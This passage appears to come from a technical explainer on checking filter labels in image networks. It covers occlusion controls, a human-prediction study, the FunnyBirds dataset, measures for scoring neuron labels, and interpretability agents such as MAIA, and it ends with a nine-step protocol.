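To keep the two sets separate, all photographs of the same dog, or all frames of one video, should go in the same set. Even then, held-out photographs can't expose a mistake that both sets share. If the dogs stand on grass in both sets, a filter that depends on a head against grass will pass both times. If the same grey rectangle covers the head in both, a filter that reacts to grey rectangles on dark fur will also pass. The test therefore needs new interventions as well as new photographs, such as a different fill, a different patch shape, or a head pasted onto a street scene.

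### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

Shuffling the part labels shows what scores look like when the labels carry no information. For each photograph, you toss a coin to decide whether the head's patch and its background control swap names, so "head" sometimes refers to background. You then recompute the filter's average score and repeat the whole procedure a few thousand times. If only 1% of the shuffles reach the real score, chance is a poor explanation for it. The test requires no further runs of the network.

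The number of photographs limits how strong this evidence can be. Ten photographs allow only 1,024 sets of coin tosses, so no filter can get a p-value below about 0.1%, which is well short of the Bonferroni cut-off. Sixteen photographs allow 65,536 sets, enough only for a filter whose score is positive in all sixteen. Using the same tosses for every filter preserves the tendency of filters' scores to rise together. The experimenter can then compare the number of filters that pass across the whole layer with the number that pass under each set of tosses.

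A filter can pass the shuffle test without responding to heads. Heads tend to be closer to the middle of a photograph than lawn is, and they have more contrast, so a filter that responds to any busy region would pass. Shuffling names only among the five parts is a harder test, and a filter that responds to the dog in general should fail it. Neither kind of shuffle distinguishes a filter that responds to heads from one that responds to the sharp fur on them.

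Another control is an untrained network with the same layers, its weights still at their random starting values. It has learned nothing about heads, so any "head filters" that the screening finds in it come from the architecture, the photographs or the patches. If the trained network gives 400 passes and the untrained one gives 250, the 400 are much weaker evidence of learning than they first seemed.

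A low count in the untrained network is weaker evidence. Training can produce strong edge detectors that react to the outline of a patch, and an untrained network may have none, so its screening could show few artefacts even if the trained network's shows many. Untrained networks also differ from one another, so it's worth running several.

### Whether people can predict the drop

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could predict how occlusion affects a unit, meaning one filter with its response averaged over the feature map. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more strongly.

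The experiment used InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet, and 18 units picked at random, one from each of two branches in nine layers. The test images for each unit were pairs of copies of photographs that activated it very strongly. Each copy had a patch 90 pixels wide, filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid. In one copy, the patch was where it lowered the unit's response most, and in the other, it was where the response stayed highest. This gave the largest difference in response that moving the patch could produce.

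All participants except a control group also had nine reference images to learn from. Some got synthetic feature visualisations, made by adjusting an image's pixels until the unit responds strongly. Others got photographs that strongly activate the unit, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.

The whole study involved 323 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The main results come from 50 workers in each of the five conditions, 250 in all, who passed checks on their attention and effort. Each made 18 choices that counted. Two of the researchers also completed every condition as experts. Guessing would give 50%, and the ranges are two standard errors:

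| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% ± 4 | 69% ± 5 |
| Photographs | 67% ± 3 | 73% ± 3 |
| Mixed | 67% ± 3 | 68% ± 4 |
| Blurred photographs | 66% ± 3 | 70% ± 4 |
| None | 60% ± 3 | 62% ± 3 |

Among the online participants, only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Synthetic images helped no more than ordinary photographs, although they were supposed to isolate what causes a unit's response.

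Some simple rules that ignore the unit came close to the accuracy achieved with reference images. Choosing the copy whose patch hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose patch hid the less varied pixels. A model of where people look reached 61%, and choosing the copy with the patch farther from the centre reached 49%. Accuracy with nine reference images was about 7 points higher than with none and 4 points higher than with the best of these rules.

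Accuracy varied widely between units. Participants did very well on a unit in the eighth layer that seems to respond to yellow and black, and worse than chance on one in the second layer. They also tended to do better when the unit's two responses were further apart. To check that the patches hadn't made the images too strange, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's top five classes before and after occlusion and found an overlap for 97.8% of the images. This is reassuring about the network's predictions, but it doesn't show whether individual filters still responded normally.

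The experiment tests people's understanding of a unit, not the accuracy of labels obtained by occlusion. The unit's measured responses to the occluded photographs were used as the correct answers. The results still give a reason to distrust labels based on top images, since people who had studied nine of them chose wrongly a third of the time.

The same design could test occlusion labels if participants saw the words "dog head" instead of reference images. For the label to be useful, they would have to pick the right copy more than 60% of the time, which is the accuracy people reach without any information about the unit.

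### Birds with removable parts

Any patch that hides a dog's head in a photograph also adds something in its place. Computer-generated animals avoid this problem because the program can redraw the scene without the part. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used this principle to build *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen from 2,592 possible combinations. The dataset contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints.

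The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. Such a bird may fit several species, and the training treats every species that has all the remaining parts as equally correct.

FunnyBirds evaluates explanations of class scores, not labels for filters. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method with six protocols. The one closest to occlusion probing removes each part in turn, records the fall in the class score, and compares the ranking of the falls with the ranking of the parts in the explanation. With $\rho_n$ for the rank correlation on image $n$, the result is

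$$SD = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n ,$$

so 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means no relation. All the methods were weak on this measure. They were better at finding the important parts than at putting them in order.

The dataset would suit filter probing because reading a filter's response takes no more work than reading a class score. Suppose drawing a bird without its beak lowers a filter's response from 10 to 4, while covering the beak with a grey patch of the same shape lowers it only to 7. The beak then contributed 6, and the patch hid half of that by adding 3. With photographs, we can't separate the effect of losing the beak from the effect of adding the patch.

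Rank correlation would summarise the comparison poorly, though. If the patch reverses the order of a filter's two most important parts and ranks the other three correctly, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95, but the filter gets the wrong label. The size of the error for each part is more informative.

Even removing the beak cleanly doesn't show whether the filter responds to the beak or just to a yellow triangle. The results also come from a network trained on cartoon birds. They can show how misleading a grey patch is in that network, but filters in a network trained on photographs may react to it differently.

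### Scores that can't detect a bad label

Many common measures of how well a label fits a filter don't distinguish good labels from bad ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the example of a unit that is active for pets, with test images showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of the active images that fit the label | Share of the images fitting the label that are active | Overlap (IoU) |
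|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets a perfect score on the first measure, the precision that Zhou and colleagues used for their cut-outs, and "dog" gets one on the second, although it is too narrow. Only the overlap ranks "pet" above both.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks and applied them to 18 measures. The Missing Labels Test randomly deletes half of the images' correct labels, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. A usable measure should give a lower score after either change. They ran both tests on real units in vision and language models and on simulated units, and counted how often the score fell noticeably.

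Five measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Their scores fell in over 90% of cases on every test. The share of active images that fit the label never fell in the Extra Labels Test. The difference in average response between images with and without the concept, another popular choice, fell in only 60% of cases in the Missing Labels Test.

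Rarity explains most of the failures. Suppose a unit is active in 10 of 10,000 images and its label fits exactly those 10. Wrongly applying the label to 10 more images lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, but halves the IoU. Sampling can also make a good measure fail. Correlation passed when the images came from the whole collection, but failed when half of them were chosen for activating the unit most.

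These checks are only a minimum, so the paper also tested whether each measure ranked the right label above wrong ones for units with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's last layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.88 for correlation, 0.81 for IoU, and 0.67 for the share of active images that fit the label.

The part score from occlusion has the same kind of limitation, because it tests selectivity only against what appears in the photographs. It needs a second measure alongside it, such as the correlation between the filter's response and the part's presence across a large, varied collection of photographs.

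A small p-value doesn't show how reliably a neuron's activation indicates the labeled object. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) lists a neuron with the confirmed label "cars". It was activated by 85% of pictures of cars and 44% of other pictures, with a p-value of 0.00003. The neuron does respond more to cars, but its activation alone is weak evidence that a picture contains one.

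### Agents that edit images

Covering part of a picture tests whether a filter needs that part to respond, while adding the part to a new picture tests whether it is enough to cause a response. Software can now make such additions from a written instruction. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes MAIA (2024), an agent built on a language model that can process images. MAIA writes short programs that fetch the photographs a unit responds to most, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response. In one experiment, it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the unit's response rose.

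MAIA's developers tested it on 100 units from each of three networks. For each label, a language model described seven pictures that should activate the unit and seven that shouldn't, and an image generator produced the pictures. MAIA's labels predicted the units' responses better than labels from MILAN, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced. MILAN chooses a description to fit the image regions where a unit is active, without running any experiments. In many cases, MAIA's labels predicted the responses about as well as human experts' labels did.

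The team also used an object detector to build 85 artificial units whose correct descriptions were known. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. People judging which description was closer to the truth chose MAIA's over MILAN's 73% of the time and over an expert's 53% of the time.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a held-out test to this design. When the agent, SAIA, concludes that a model relies on an attribute, it generates new images with and without that attribute. If the model's scores don't separate the two groups, SAIA starts again, for up to ten rounds. The paper evaluates SAIA on 130 models built to depend on a known attribute, such as a bird detector that works best on beaches. The scores come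 from whole models, but the method requires only one number per image, so it would also work for filters.

The attribute descriptions were scored on 20 new images, ten of which should give a high score and ten a low one. SAIA did better than a MAIA-style agent without the self-test, and better than the best of ten such agents. On five models that responded only to two attributes together, SAIA found both in 80% of cases, and the MAIA-style agent never did. On five models that responded to either attribute, SAIA found both in only 20%. Occlusion has the same problem with a filter that responds to either wheel of a car.

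Twenty pictures are a small sample for judging a single label. Someone guessing at random would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. An agent that revises its label after each test also needs a final test on new pictures, because it used the earlier ones to revise the label.

An editing program may change more than the bow tie, or fail to change it. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* reports that some neurons respond less to generated pictures than to real ones, so a weak response to a generated dog head doesn't prove that the label is wrong. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to refine labels over several rounds, and checks whether a unit's responses change when a different image generator makes the pictures.

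Labels that are too narrow can also pass this kind of test. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) scores a label by the share of pictures generated from it that strongly activate the unit. If a unit responds to all dogs, "poodle" could get a perfect score. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying only on generated pictures.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in monkeys' visual systems, has a control worth copying. It transforms each generated picture in many ways, such as by rotating it, and keeps the version with the best predicted response. Trying many versions would improve the result for any picture, so the study puts unrelated photographs through the same steps for comparison.

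Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), using MAIA to describe 100 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 cost about $65, including repeats for about ten units that got no description the first time. At that rate, describing the 4,224 filters of VGG-16 would cost around $2,700. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a version of MAIA on a small local model and makes it conclude after 25 rounds.

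*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on comparing an agent's labels with published ones. The study used language models instead of CNNs. The model behind its agent showed signs of having memorised the published answers for at least one task, and some of the published answers were doubtful. For example, one component labelled "previous-token" gave the most attention to the previous word or word fragment in only 42% of cases. An agent labelling a much-studied network such as AlexNet could likewise repeat memorised labels, so its labels should be tested on whether they predict responses to new images.

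### A protocol for filter occlusion

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the parts, the response summary and the cut-off before the first run. | Trying settings until a label appears |
| 2. Split the photographs into a screening set and a confirmation set, keeping each animal in one set. | Testing a label on near-copies of the images that suggested it |
| 3. Screen every filter, with a matched background control for every part. | Mistaking a reaction to any patch for a reaction to the part |
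| 4. Repeat the scoring with shuffled labels, and the whole screening on several untrained networks. | Passes due to chance, the architecture or the photographs |
| 5. Test the candidate filters on the confirmation set, with several fills and patch shapes. | Lucky scores and reactions to one kind of occluder |
| 6. Correlate each filter's response with the part's presence in a large, varied collection. | Labels that are too narrow or too broad, including those of polysemantic filters |
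| 7. Add the part to new pictures, and separately add what usually comes with it, such as fur. | Naming the part when the filter responds to its companion |
| 8. Give someone only the label and have them predict which of two patches lowers the response more. | Labels too vague to predict anything |
| 9. Report how many filters entered each step and how many passed. | Presenting a few good filters as typical of the layer |

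The occlusion itself takes little compute. With five parts and 100 photographs in each set, screening takes 1,100 forward passes, and confirmation takes 3,100 with three fills and one patch shape. The total of 4,200 is less than the 5,184 passes for a single sliding-patch map. Each untrained network adds another 1,100 passes.
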